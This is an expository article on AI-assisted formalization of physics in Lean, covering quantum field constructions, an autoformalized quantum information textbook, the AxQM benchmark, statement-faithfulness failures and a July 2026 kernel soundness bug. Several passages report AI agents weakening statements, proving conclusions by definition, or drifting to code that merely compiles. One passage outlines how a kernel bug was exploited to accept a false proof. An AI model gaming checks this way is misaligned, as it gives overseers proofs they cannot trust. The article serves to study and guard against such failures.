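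Douglas (2026) estimated in *Formalization of quantum field theory* that the work took just over one person-year in total, roughly ten times faster than past formalization. The speedup comes from a comparison with other projects, so it is only a rough measure of what the assistants contributed.

Progress was already faster by the end of the project. In February 2026 Claude Code proved Bochner's theorem, the finite-dimensional counterpart of Minlos' theorem, almost on its own in two days. Agents can now produce far larger proofs, but in October 2026 Krippendorf and colleagues still judged AI weaker at choosing definitions and designing libraries than at writing proofs. The free-field project has adapted its safeguards accordingly. According to Reservoir, its build fails if a change alters the statement of a main theorem, adds an axiom or introduces a `sorry`, so agents can rewrite proofs but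 cannot weaken the main theorems unnoticed.

### Beyond the free field

In an online discussion of *Formalization of QFT*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected that nobody seriously doubted these proofs, that formalizing them does not help people understand the ideas, and that better exposition would be more useful. Yoh Tanimoto replied that restating the problem has helped before, as when Osterwalder and Schrader's Euclidean axioms led to theories that had been hard to construct directly. Woit is right about the free field alone, but the stronger case for the work is that later constructions can reuse it. Reservoir lists five projects that depend on the library containing Minlos' theorem, including one on lattice gauge theory, but all five are Douglas's own, so the wider benefit is still mostly a hope.

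The team named the reconstruction theorem, which turns a Euclidean theory into a quantum theory in real time, as one of its next steps, and Douglas and Xi Yin are working on it. A supporting library by Douglas deals with one central ingredient, the passage from the Euclidean operators e^(−tH) to the quantum-mechanical operators e^(itH), where H is the energy. Until the formalization is finished, the step from the five axioms to quantum mechanics relies on proofs on paper.

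#### Interacting fields in two dimensions

The simplest way to make a scalar field interact is to add a term such as λφ⁴ to the action. This fails in four dimensions, where Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that defining the field on a grid and taking the spacing to zero leaves only a free field. The construction works in two dimensions, and the Lean project pphi2 follows a proof of this from around 1970. The project also starts from a grid, and it covers any even polynomial of degree at least four that is bounded below. The table gives its state in July 2026, according to Reservoir's *pphi2* (2026).

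| Spacetime | Axioms covered | Statements still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Torus (space and time both closed) | OS0–OS2 | none |
| Cylinder (space closed, time infinite) | OS0–OS3 | 2 |
| Plane | OS0–OS4 | 5 |

One of the five assumptions for the plane is that the limiting measure exists. An earlier version had a Lean proof of this, but its definition of a limit was so loose that the empty theory, whose measure is concentrated on φ = 0, again qualified. In July the project tightened the definition and replaced the proof with an openly labelled axiom. It also deleted two other axioms that had turned out to be false and that no theorem had used.

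A separate theorem, with no added axioms, shows that the theory on the torus interacts when the coupling is weak. For a free field, Wick's theorem makes the average of four fields equal to the sum over the three ways of pairing them. For the torus theory, the average is strictly smaller than that sum. The project does not yet have a single theorem giving a field on the plane that satisfies all five axioms and interacts.

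#### Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the force that binds quarks. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that the theory exists in four dimensions for every compact simple symmetry group and has a mass gap. A mass gap means that every state other than the vacuum has at least some fixed positive energy. For the free field, the gap is m, which the construction takes as an input. The classical Yang–Mills equations contain no mass, so the gap has to arise from the interaction.

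In March 2026 Douglas and the others described four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory as "far beyond present-day mathematical physics". By the end of October an OpenAI model had proved that the theory exists. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages. There is also a Lean version. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* outlines OpenAI's wider result, which also concerns the full theory of quarks and gluons and completions of the Standard Model.

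OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, whose members include Douglas and Jaffe. Lean had already checked that the proof was valid, so the committee concentrated on whether its definitions and statements were the standard ones. On 25 November, the committee reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed. General axioms like OS0–OS4 could not have shown that the theory was Yang–Mills, because they do not distinguish one theory from another, and even the empty theory satisfies them.

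The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. It released the remaining material without assessing it. The mass gap is still unproved, and Antipov (2026) noted on 1 December, in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, that the million-dollar question remains open.

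## A quantum mechanics textbook formalized by AI

The people who built the free field in Lean wrote its definitions and axioms themselves and left most of the proofs to coding assistants. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, December 2026) describes an AI system that wrote the definitions, statements and proofs for most of a textbook, Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*. The system started with only the text, a mathematical foundation and the postulates of quantum mechanics. It formalized 505 of the 509 items in its scope, with no human intervention in the content of any item. Researchers call this autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary text into the language of a proof assistant.

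### What the system formalized

Yin, Koppens and colleagues extracted 687 items from the book, each a numbered theorem, exercise, problem or example. They then excluded from their scope essay prompts, graph plotting, intuitive arguments, numerical computations, open research problems and anything about infinite-dimensional systems. The 505 formalized items are 99% of those in scope and 74% of all 687.

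The system also corrected 24 errors in the book, about one for every 21 items in scope. Because a false statement has no proof, the system had to change any false exercise before it could continue. However, an agent that may correct the book could also replace a difficult statement with an easier one, and Lean would accept either change. With only 24 corrections, a person can check for this by comparing each one with the printed version.

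Three research papers and 28 landmark theorems from outside the book were then formalized using the same library. This was a useful test of its definitions, because agents that write a definition for one exercise can easily make it too narrow for anything else. A library of such definitions would have been a poor basis for research results.

### Planning, writing, reviewing and repairing

The system's agents plan, write, review and repair the library. They coordinate through live knowledge graphs, which are networks of items and the relations between them, updated as the work proceeds.

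Planning matters because the results depend on one another. If two agents defined a quantum channel (the general form of a physical operation on a quantum state) in different ways, theorems about one version would not apply to the other. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, a system for competition problems, planning begins with a blueprint that separates the physical laws, given values, earlier results and claim to prove. An agent then searches Mathlib and PhysLean for existing definitions before writing new ones.

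An AI formalizes a statement largely by submitting code to Lean, reading the error messages and trying again. *MerLean* (Ren, Li and Qi, 2026) formalized 114 statements from three quantum computing papers in under 42 hours. Theorems took an average of 22 compilation attempts and 40 minutes each, while remarks took seven attempts and 11 minutes. In one of the papers, 9% of the statements needed added axioms because Mathlib lacked the underlying mathematics.

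A reviewer has to look for faults that Lean cannot detect. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), the reviewer compares each formal statement with the original problem and rejects the statement if it omits a physical law, is a tautology or assumes the answer. Once approved, the statement is frozen so that the agent writing the proof cannot weaken it.

Fixing an error can require changes to work finished much earlier. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026), an orchestrator agent assigned tasks to the other agents. When a review found that a theorem was weaker than intended, the orchestrator sent agents to derive the right one and delete the old version, which they did "somewhat reluctantly". In one case, the agents had set up the main theorem under a special condition, and they reorganized the proof on their own once they had the corrected statement.

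Many researchers still guide the AI at this stage. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) used agents based on Claude and GPT, but people guided the definitions and types and redirected proofs that had become too specialized. Koppens's system had no such guidance for individual items, though people chose the book, the postulates and the restriction to finite dimensions. For the benchmark described below, they also checked statements against the textbook.

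### The postulate layer

Nielsen and Chuang base quantum mechanics on four postulates:

1. An isolated system has a Hilbert space, and its state is a vector ψ of length 1 in that space.
2. A closed system evolves by a unitary operator, so ψ becomes Uψ.
3. A measurement is a list of operators Mₘ, one for each result m, for which the sum of all Mₘ†Mₘ is the identity. Result m has probability ‖Mₘψ‖².
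4. The space of a combined system is the tensor product of the spaces of its parts.

Koppens puts the postulates in a layer of their own, which separates the physics in the library from the mathematics. The proof of the no-cloning theorem uses both. The algebra that leads to x = x² is pure mathematics. The claim that a copying machine acts as a unitary operator on the combined space of original and blank is physics, and it comes from postulates 2 and 4. The proof doesn't use postulate 3, which covers measurement, so the theorem would still hold under a different theory of measurement.

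Other libraries mark this boundary with names and documentation, which Lean doesn't check. Koppens calls this the first physics library to enforce the boundary formally. Types can enforce such a boundary. If physical states and vectors have different types, for example, a theorem about vectors cannot apply to a state until someone uses the postulate that connects the two. A reader can then trace a result to the postulates behind it, much as the Budapest group wanted to trace theorems to axioms. The postulates are also unlikely to introduce a contradiction, since ordinary vectors and matrices satisfy all four.

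According to Koppens, the system could work for any field of physics with a core of formal postulates. That condition excludes a good deal of physics. The theory of superconductors starts from an approximation that physicists have only partly justified, and many calculations in particle physics begin with equations chosen for the purpose. For this reason, Physlib's contributors refuse to tie their library to one set of axioms. A postulate layer suits quantum information because almost everything in the field follows from the same four postulates.

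### AxQM, a benchmark from the same book

Yin and colleagues turned 479 of the 505 items into AxQM, a set of 1,019 tasks for testing AI systems. Each task is a formal statement without its proof, and one exercise can produce several tasks. They dropped the other 26 items for reasons such as the theorem already being in Mathlib or the item being a definition with nothing to prove.

Grading needs no human judgment because a solution passes if it compiles, adds no axioms and does not depend on a `sorry`. Every task has a known solution, but the developers keep the solutions private to keep them out of the training data of the models they want to test. They published 3,519 of the complete library's 10,560 declarations, which is enough to state the tasks.

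About 47% of the tasks have reference proofs in the two shortest of five categories, and some are one-line identities. Others are harder than they look in print. Exercise 9.9 asks students to show that every quantum channel E leaves some density operator unchanged, and suggests using Schauder's fixed-point theorem. Mathlib has neither that theorem nor the simpler one by Brouwer, so the reference proof takes averages instead. Start with any density operator ρ and let

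ρₙ = (ρ + E(ρ) + E²(ρ) + … + Eⁿ⁻¹(ρ))/n

Applying E to ρₙ shifts every term by one place, so E(ρₙ) − ρₙ = (Eⁿ(ρ) − ρ)/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The density operators of a finite-dimensional system form a closed and bounded set, so a subsequence of the averages ρₙ converges to a density operator, which E leaves unchanged. If E flips a qubit and ρ is the state |0⟩, the averages approach an equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩.

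In 387 of the tasks, the reference proof uses the result of another task. AxQM can therefore test a model on each task separately or on the tasks in order, with earlier results available to later proofs. Testing in order is closer to how a student works through the book.

#### Changing Mathlib for systems with many parts

Yin and colleagues had to edit Mathlib before they could state tasks about several qubits. The complex conjugate in the inner product caused the difficulty. If v has length 1, then iv should too, so ⟨iv, iv⟩ must be 1. Pulling out both factors of i unchanged would give i · i = −1. Physicists therefore take the conjugate of the first factor, which gives (−i) · i = 1.

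The inner product of two states of n separate parts is the product of n ordinary ones:

⟨v₁⊗…⊗vₙ, w₁⊗…⊗wₙ⟩ = ⟨v₁, w₁⟩ · … · ⟨vₙ, wₙ⟩

Mathlib's method for extending this formula to entangled states is to show that the right side is linear in each vector separately. But multiplying v₁ by c multiplies the right side by the conjugate of c, and Mathlib's type `MultilinearMap` allows only a factor of c. The edited version allows σ(c), where σ can be any function that respects addition and multiplication. Conjugation is one such function, and taking σ(c) = c recovers the original definition.

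Mathlib's developers had already made the same change for functions of one vector, which is enough for systems with two parts. A library could build larger systems from pairs, but Lean would then treat (A⊗B)⊗C and A⊗(B⊗C) as different types. The general version required changes to 24 files and was under review for inclusion in Mathlib in September 2026.

#### Shared definitions

A mistaken definition can go unnoticed if only one theorem uses it, so Yin and colleagues measured how much of the library different items share. For each item, they listed every declaration it depends on, directly or indirectly. For the median item, at least one other item also depends on 84% of that list. Well over a hundred items depend on each of the Pauli matrices X, Y and Z.

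How much this protects against errors depends on what the other items prove. If the library had the wrong sign for Y, Y² = I would still hold and Y's eigenvalues would still be 1 and −1, but XY = iZ would fail. A single item that relied on XY = iZ would therefore expose the mistake, but a hundred that relied only on Y² = I or the eigenvalues would not. The threshold of "at least one other item" is also low. The measure is good evidence that the basic definitions are correct, because they appear in many different identities, but weaker evidence for the specialized ones.

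### Earlier tests of AI on formal physics

Before AxQM, tests of this kind had at most 250 tasks. Lean4Physics includes a set of 200 problems that its developers describe as the first such test for physics in Lean. Li and colleagues took 104 problems from university textbooks and 96 from competitions, and about half concern mechanics. One expert wrote each formal statement and at least two others checked it. Eight models had 16 attempts at each proof, with and without the project's library of units and physical laws. A problem counted as solved if Lean accepted any of the 16 attempts. The table shows results for five of the models.

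| Model (2025) | Solved without the library | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 9.0% | 12.5% |

The last two are small models trained to prove mathematical theorems. Without the library, they outperformed the general models, which did very poorly. The library helped these specialists little, but it helped two of the general models overtake them by a wide margin. On the 34 hardest problems, which rely most on the library's own theorems, Kimina-Prover solved three and all three general models solved none.

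*PhysProver* tried to teach a small model to prove physics theorems. It took 2,933 training theorems from PhysLean and used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to propose ten variations on each. Only 24% of the 29,330 proposals were well-formed Lean, and existing AI systems could prove 2,608 of those. *PhysProver* then trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on these and the original theorems, 5,541 in all, with a reward of 1 whenever Lean accepted a proof and 0 otherwise.

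The test used 250 other lemmas from PhysLean, again with 16 attempts each. The trained model proved 36.4% of them, compared with 34.0% before training, 34.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 26.4% for GPT-5. The improvement from training is only six lemmas and could plausibly disappear if the test were repeated.

One of those lemmas, from the library's proof of Wick's theorem, states that the normal ordering of a contraction is zero, because normal ordering turns both terms of a₁c₂ − c₂a₁ into c₂a₁. The original model cited two lemmas that do not exist, while the trained model used real lemmas from the file it was given. In a separate experiment, training the model to imitate PhysLean's human-written proofs lowered its score to 27.6%.

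These scores, from models released in 2024 and 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. The models also had to write complete proofs in independent attempts, whereas current agents read Lean's error messages and revise. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2025), in *Ax-Prover*, had already built a team of agents that could prove theorems in mathematics and quantum physics, alone or with a person. A year later the mathematician Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, wrote that formalizing research-level mathematics had gone from possible to easy within six months. One of Armstrong's examples, a theorem on the equations of fluid flow, took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines of code to formalize. By November, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) described agents that find new quantum programs and prove them correct in Lean.

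*Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 76 tasks designed for agents, some with faulty statements. Yin and colleagues released AxQM without scores for any model. Since AI agents had already helped produce proofs for all its tasks, a strong agent with enough time should solve most of them. AxQM will probably be more useful for comparing cheaper models or measuring how quickly an agent learns an unfamiliar library. Other benchmarks, including FormalScience's, require a formal statement instead of a proof, and the kernel cannot grade such statements.

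### Why finite dimensions make the book easier

The system worked on a part of quantum mechanics in which every operator is a finite matrix. The result in Exercise 9.9, for example, is false outside it. Take a system with infinitely many levels, numbered from 0, and a channel that moves each level to the next. In a state that this channel leaves unchanged, level 0 would have probability zero, because nothing moves into it. Level 1 would then also have probability zero, as would every higher level, so the probabilities could not add up to 1. The proof fails because the density operators no longer form a compact set, and the averages can spread out over ever higher levels.

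Position and momentum need such a system. Their operators x and p satisfy

xp − px = iħ

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For n × n matrices, xp and px have the same trace, so the left side has trace zero, but the right side has trace iħn. No finite matrices can satisfy the equation.

Even in infinitely many dimensions, x and p cannot both be bounded. An operator is bounded if it stretches every vector by at most some fixed factor, and ‖x‖ denotes the smallest such factor for x. The equation above implies xⁿp − pxⁿ = iħn·xⁿ⁻¹ for every positive integer n. If both operators were bounded, comparing the sizes of the two sides would give ħn ≤ 2‖x‖‖p‖ for every n, which is impossible because the right side is fixed. For a particle on a line, both operators are unbounded.

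An unbounded operator of this kind does not act on every state. Suppose the probability density |ψ|² of a particle's position is 1/(π(1 + x²)). Then ψ is a valid state, but the average of x² is infinite, so x times ψ is not a vector in the Hilbert space. The definition of x therefore has to include a domain, the set of states on which it acts. Mathlib defines the square root of a negative number as zero, but returning zero for states outside the domain would make the operator nonlinear. Mathlib has a type for linear maps with a domain, but every sum or product of two such operators requires an argument about where it is defined.

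The domain can also change the physics. For a particle confined to a segment of length L, momentum is −iħ times the derivative of ψ. If the domain requires ψ to be zero at both ends, momentum has no eigenvectors, because they would have the form e^(ikx), which is never zero. If it instead requires ψ(L) = e^(iθ)ψ(0) for some fixed angle θ, the possible momenta are ħ(θ + 2πj)/L for whole numbers j. Different angles therefore give different possible momenta, even though the derivative formula is the same. Only the second kind of domain makes momentum *self-adjoint*, the property that guarantees real-valued results with sensible probabilities. A matrix is self-adjoint if it equals its conjugate transpose.

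The postulates would need changes too. A position measurement has a continuous range of results, so the third postulate's list of operators would have to become a rule that assigns a projection to each interval. Deriving this rule for a given operator requires the spectral theorem for unbounded operators. The second postulate would require a proof that the energy operator generates a unitary evolution, and whether it does also depends on the operator's domain.

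Some of the necessary analysis now exists in Lean. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, 2026) develops Sobolev spaces, which extend derivatives to functions that are not smooth, and proves a spectral theorem for a class of differential operators. This class includes the energy operator for a particle in a box with impenetrable walls. An atom that can lose an electron also has a continuous range of energies, so it requires analysis beyond this theorem.

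Agents now formalize analysis so quickly that missing theorems are unlikely to delay the formalization of an ordinary quantum mechanics textbook for long. The textbook's non-rigorous statements would cause more trouble. For example, physicists write |x⟩ for a particle located exactly at x and calculate with it as a vector, although no such vector exists in the Hilbert space. An autonomous system would have to replace each of these statements with a rigorous one, and people would have to check far more than 24 changes.

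## What a checked proof can still get wrong

Reviewers of an AI-formalized textbook look for statements that Lean accepts but that do not mean what the book means. In a minimal example from Yin and colleagues, `One` and `Two` are both names for the number 0, so Lean accepts a proof that `One + One = Two`.

Some misstatements are discovered because they can't be proved. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to claims of that kind, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not require the numbers to be positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. A statement that is too strong usually fails in this way, but one that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended claim, so people can prove it without having to recheck the statement.

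### A conclusion turned into a definition

A textbook might ask for a proof that a particle starting from rest with constant acceleration travels a distance that grows as the square of the time. Yin and colleagues show a formalization that compiles:

```
def distanceTraveled (a t : ℝ) : ℝ := a * t ^ 2 / 2

theorem distanceTraveled_eq (a t : ℝ) :
    distanceTraveled a t = a * t ^ 2 / 2 := rfl
```

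The term `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides are the same by definition. The code has no `sorry` and no added axioms, but it does not model motion. If it had `t ^ 3` in both places, it would "prove" that distance grows as the cube of time.

A faithful version needs a trajectory x, a function from times to positions, and has to derive the formula from the acceleration:

```
theorem position_eq (x v : ℝ → ℝ) (a : ℝ)
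    (hx : ∀ t, HasDerivAt x (v t) t)
    (hv : ∀ t, HasDerivAt v a t)
    (x0 : x 0 = 0) (v0 : v 0 = 0) (t : ℝ) :
    x t = a * t ^ 2 / 2
```

The first two hypotheses state that v is the derivative of x and that a is the derivative of v. The other two put the particle at rest at the origin at time 0. The proof now has to integrate twice, first to get v = at and then to get x = at²/2. Replacing the square with a cube would make the theorem false.

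The choice of `HasDerivAt` matters because Mathlib's other option, `deriv`, returns 0 wherever a derivative does not exist. Hypotheses written with `deriv` alone would allow a particle to jump from position 0 to position 1 at time 0, since its velocity and acceleration would still be recorded as zero at all times. The theorem would then be false for a = 0, and the failed proof would expose the mistake.

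Krippendorf and colleagues describe a common failure in which a theorem's name suggests a physical identity, but its proof only unfolds a definition. They would like software to detect such theorems. It could flag every theorem proved by `rfl`, but a person would still have to sort through the results, because many useful basic lemmas have the same proof.

### Quantifiers in the wrong order

Yin and colleagues found two subtler faults among the 76 tasks of an earlier benchmark on quantum algorithms and information. One task is about simulating a system whose energy is a sum of two parts. A quantum computer can alternate m short steps of evolution under each part, and the error f(m) shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, meaning that there is a fixed number K such that f(m) ≤ K/m for every m.

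The formal statement instead has the form "for every m there is a K such that f(m) ≤ K/m". This is true of any f, because K can be m·f(m). Even an error that grows as m² satisfies it, with K = m³.

The 2006 paper on the Higgs potential mixed up the same two quantifiers when it accepted a separate bound for each direction instead of one bound for all directions. That mistake was in the argument, so trying to formalize the argument exposed it. The benchmark's mistake is in the statement itself, and the kernel can't detect it because it only checks whether the proof establishes the statement as written.

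### The hard step as a hypothesis

The other faulty task is about phase estimation, a quantum algorithm that is a central part of Shor's algorithm. Given a gate and one of its eigenvectors |u⟩, with eigenvalue e^(2πiφ), phase estimation writes φ into a register. If the register can hold N values and φ is a multiple of 1/N, the result is exactly Nφ. For example, if N = 8 and φ = 3/8, the register ends up holding 3.

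The task is to prove that the algorithm turns α|u₁⟩ + β|u₂⟩ into α|Nφ₁⟩|u₁⟩ + β|Nφ₂⟩|u₂⟩. But its formal statement assumes that the circuit gives the right result for any single eigenvector, without ever constructing the circuit. The rest follows at once because quantum gates are linear.

Hypotheses are normal in formal physics, and this theorem would be fine as a lemma about extending phase estimation to superpositions, but the task wrongly presents it as a result about the algorithm. The hypothesis is at least visible in the theorem's statement. An assumption is harder to notice when it is a field of a structure, like the positive mass in `Particle`, because the statement shows only the structure's name. The command `#print axioms` doesn't list either kind of assumption.

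### Content that drifts away

Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026), in *FormalScience*, measured how much physics goes missing when an AI system keeps rewriting code until it compiles. One physics expert worked with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for a month, at a cost of about $50, to formalize 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. The models revised each proof in response to Lean's errors, and the expert judged whether the code still matched the problem. All 200 results compile. Meadows and colleagues then sorted the remaining differences into four overlapping categories:

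- *Notational collapse* affects more than 75% of the quantum mechanics proofs. In one problem, the code declares the quantum state |Ψ⟩, a vector, as a single complex number. What Lean checks is that a complex number times its conjugate equals the square of its size. The state space and the integral in the original solution are gone.
- *Abstraction elevation* affects about 25% of all the problems. One asks for the energy needed to bring a charge from infinity to a distance r, which requires an integral along a path. The code starts from the potential at the two ends, sets the one at infinity to zero, and proves that x − 0 = x.
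- *Proof strategy substitution*, in about a third of the problems, reaches the intended statement by a different route.
- *Implicit premise selection*, in about 25%, makes an unstated assumption explicit, such as that a denominator is not zero. Meadows and colleagues consider this an improvement, though it rarely occurs without one of the other changes.

Only the first two necessarily lose physical content. A different proof of the right statement is harmless unless the goal was to formalize a particular method.

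Representing operators as numbers would be an even worse error than representing a state as a number. Position and momentum satisfy xp − px = iħ, but for complex numbers xp − px is always 0. If a theorem declared x and p as complex numbers and assumed xp − px = iħ, its assumptions would be contradictory, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion.

Meadows and colleagues attribute much of the drift to Mathlib's lack of vector calculus and of Dirac notation, the |Ψ⟩ symbols of quantum mechanics. When models have no type for a quantum state, they use whatever compiles. Lean now has quantum libraries that supply such types, so the measured rates probably overstate how much drift occurs when people use those libraries.

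### Why physics is more exposed

Mathematicians misstate theorems too, but the objects in a mathematics text usually have standard definitions, whereas a physical object can have several mathematical models. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that a formalization can treat electromagnetic fields and potentials as smooth functions, as distributions or as geometric objects called connections. Each choice makes different theorems available, and the text being formalized may not specify which to use.

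Physicists also use the same equation as a definition in one place and a law in another, as with Ohm's law, V = IR. If R is defined as voltage divided by current, the equation holds for every device that carries a current, including a diode. The law is the further claim that R stays the same when the current changes. A textbook can write both as V = IR, and an AI system that only has to produce code that compiles has a strong incentive to choose the definition.

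### Tests for a definition

Authors can test a definition by proving *characterizing lemmas*, which show that the defined object has the properties it should, including the right special cases, limits and symmetries. Krippendorf and colleagues compare these lemmas to programmers' unit tests and report that many physics projects require them before accepting a definition.

A handful of tests can miss a wrong formula. In special relativity, the kinetic energy of a particle is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Suppose a library defined it as ½γmv² instead. This formula would pass tests that it is zero at rest, is the same for v and −v, approaches ½mv² at low speeds, and grows without limit near the speed of light. But at six-tenths of the speed of light, it gives 0.225mc² instead of the correct 0.25mc².

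A better test is that the derivative of kinetic energy with respect to momentum equals the velocity. The wrong formula gives 0.82v at that speed. This property and the value zero at rest together determine the kinetic energy completely, so no wrong formula can satisfy both. Lean can check a proof of that uniqueness too. Lemmas would supply the physics missing from `distanceTraveled` in the same way, by showing that its second derivative in time is a and that it and its first derivative are zero at time 0.

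Tests that consist only of equations can miss errors, because trivial objects satisfy so many equations. When `One` and `Two` both equal 0, every sum and product of the two is 0, and only a lemma such as `One ≠ Two` fails. Similarly, when the free quantum field's covariance was accidentally zero, the resulting empty theory satisfied all five axioms. A useful set of tests therefore includes at least one quantity that must be nonzero.

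### Trust by review and trust by reuse

Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish two reasons to rely on a definition someone else wrote. One is trust by authority, where a reviewer other than the author has checked the definition. The other is trust by reuse, where many later results depend on the definition and some would have failed if it were wrong.

Reviewers are scarce, even for famous theorems. A Xena Project post describes a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list.

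Readers may not make even quick checks, such as whether the Lean code states the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, and the Xena Project counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume so.

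According to the Xena Project, the best evidence that the definitions in the classification of finite simple groups are correct is the proof itself. The classification theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If one group on the list is defined incorrectly, the real group is missing and the theorem is false. But if the list has an unnecessary extra entry, the theorem is still true, so the proof would not reveal the mistake.

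In physics, reusing a definition can also fail to reveal an error in it. Without charges or currents, Maxwell's equations keep the same form when the electric and magnetic fields are swapped, with a factor of c and one change of sign. A library that had swapped the two fields could therefore contain many correct theorems about light in empty space, and the mistake would surface only when someone added a charge. A physicist reading the definition alongside its documentation would be much more likely to notice it.

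Reviewers easily overlook a wrong sign or a missing edge case, but a demanding later theorem may expose it. It therefore makes sense for them to focus on the definitions closest to the physical claim and rely on reuse to test the underlying mathematics. In PhyslibAlpha, where contributions get only a brief review, most of the assurance has to come from reuse.

### Asking another AI

An AI reviewer could do some of this work. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest that it could compare a definition with reference books, list the properties already proved and look for suspicious hypotheses. They also warn that this replaces trust in the author with trust in the reviewer.

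Meadows and colleagues' data show that the verdict on a Lean translation can depend heavily on which AI reviews it. They asked several models to translate their 200 problem statements into Lean in one attempt. Two models, GPT-4.1-mini and a version of one of the translating models, then judged whether each translation preserved the problem's logical content.

| Model | Compiles | Faithful according to GPT-4.1-mini | Faithful according to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
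|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-7B | 51.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.5% | 76.5% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | 13.0% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 73.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.0% | 24.0% | 9.0% |

Both judges ranked GPT-5.1 first, but one rated GPT-OSS-20B far more faithful than Kimina-7B, while the other rated it slightly less faithful. Both judges are small by current standards, and newer ones should do better. The table also shows that compilation is weak evidence of faithfulness. Kimina-7B produced the most code that compiled, but the first judge rated its code the least faithful.

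An AI reviewer is more useful when it has to back up an objection with a proof. A reviewer that suspects the quantifiers are swapped could prove in Lean that the statement also holds for an error of m². The kernel would check this proof, and a person could immediately see that the statement is too weak without having to trust either AI. Krippendorf and colleagues likewise expect AI to strengthen trust by reuse, because it can generate sanity checks that would fail if a definition were wrong.

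### The kernel bug of July 2026

All these safeguards assume that the kernel works. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. The file had no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

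The bug involved types with parameters, such as the type of lists, which has a parameter for the type of its elements. A parameter is called phantom if none of the data in the type uses it. For certain types nested inside others, the kernel constructed an auxiliary type that omitted the phantom parameters, so it never checked the terms supplied for them. An invalid term there was enough to derive a contradiction. The exploit required a program that sent its definition straight to the kernel, because an earlier stage of Lean checks these terms in ordinary code.

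An audit of axioms would not have caught the false proof. It depended on no axioms, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, a copy of the bug's entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda did check the term that the kernel skipped, but the exploit used a term that this version wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developer had already fixed the bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

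In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, concludes that independent checking is of little value. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He acknowledges, however, that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, had caught all of them. These mistakes were found through deliberate attacks rather than in real projects, but they show that a second checker with different code stops most exploits of the first.

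#### Verified checkers

Lean has since added stronger protection. Version 4.35.0 includes the command `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming that the underlying set theory is. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The compiler used to build it could still have bugs, so another of the four, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

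Trusting Lean's logic requires a modest assumption about set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier proofs that the logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, extended with infinitely many "inaccessible" infinite sizes, is consistent.

Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's users turned to con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

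#### Checking the right theorem

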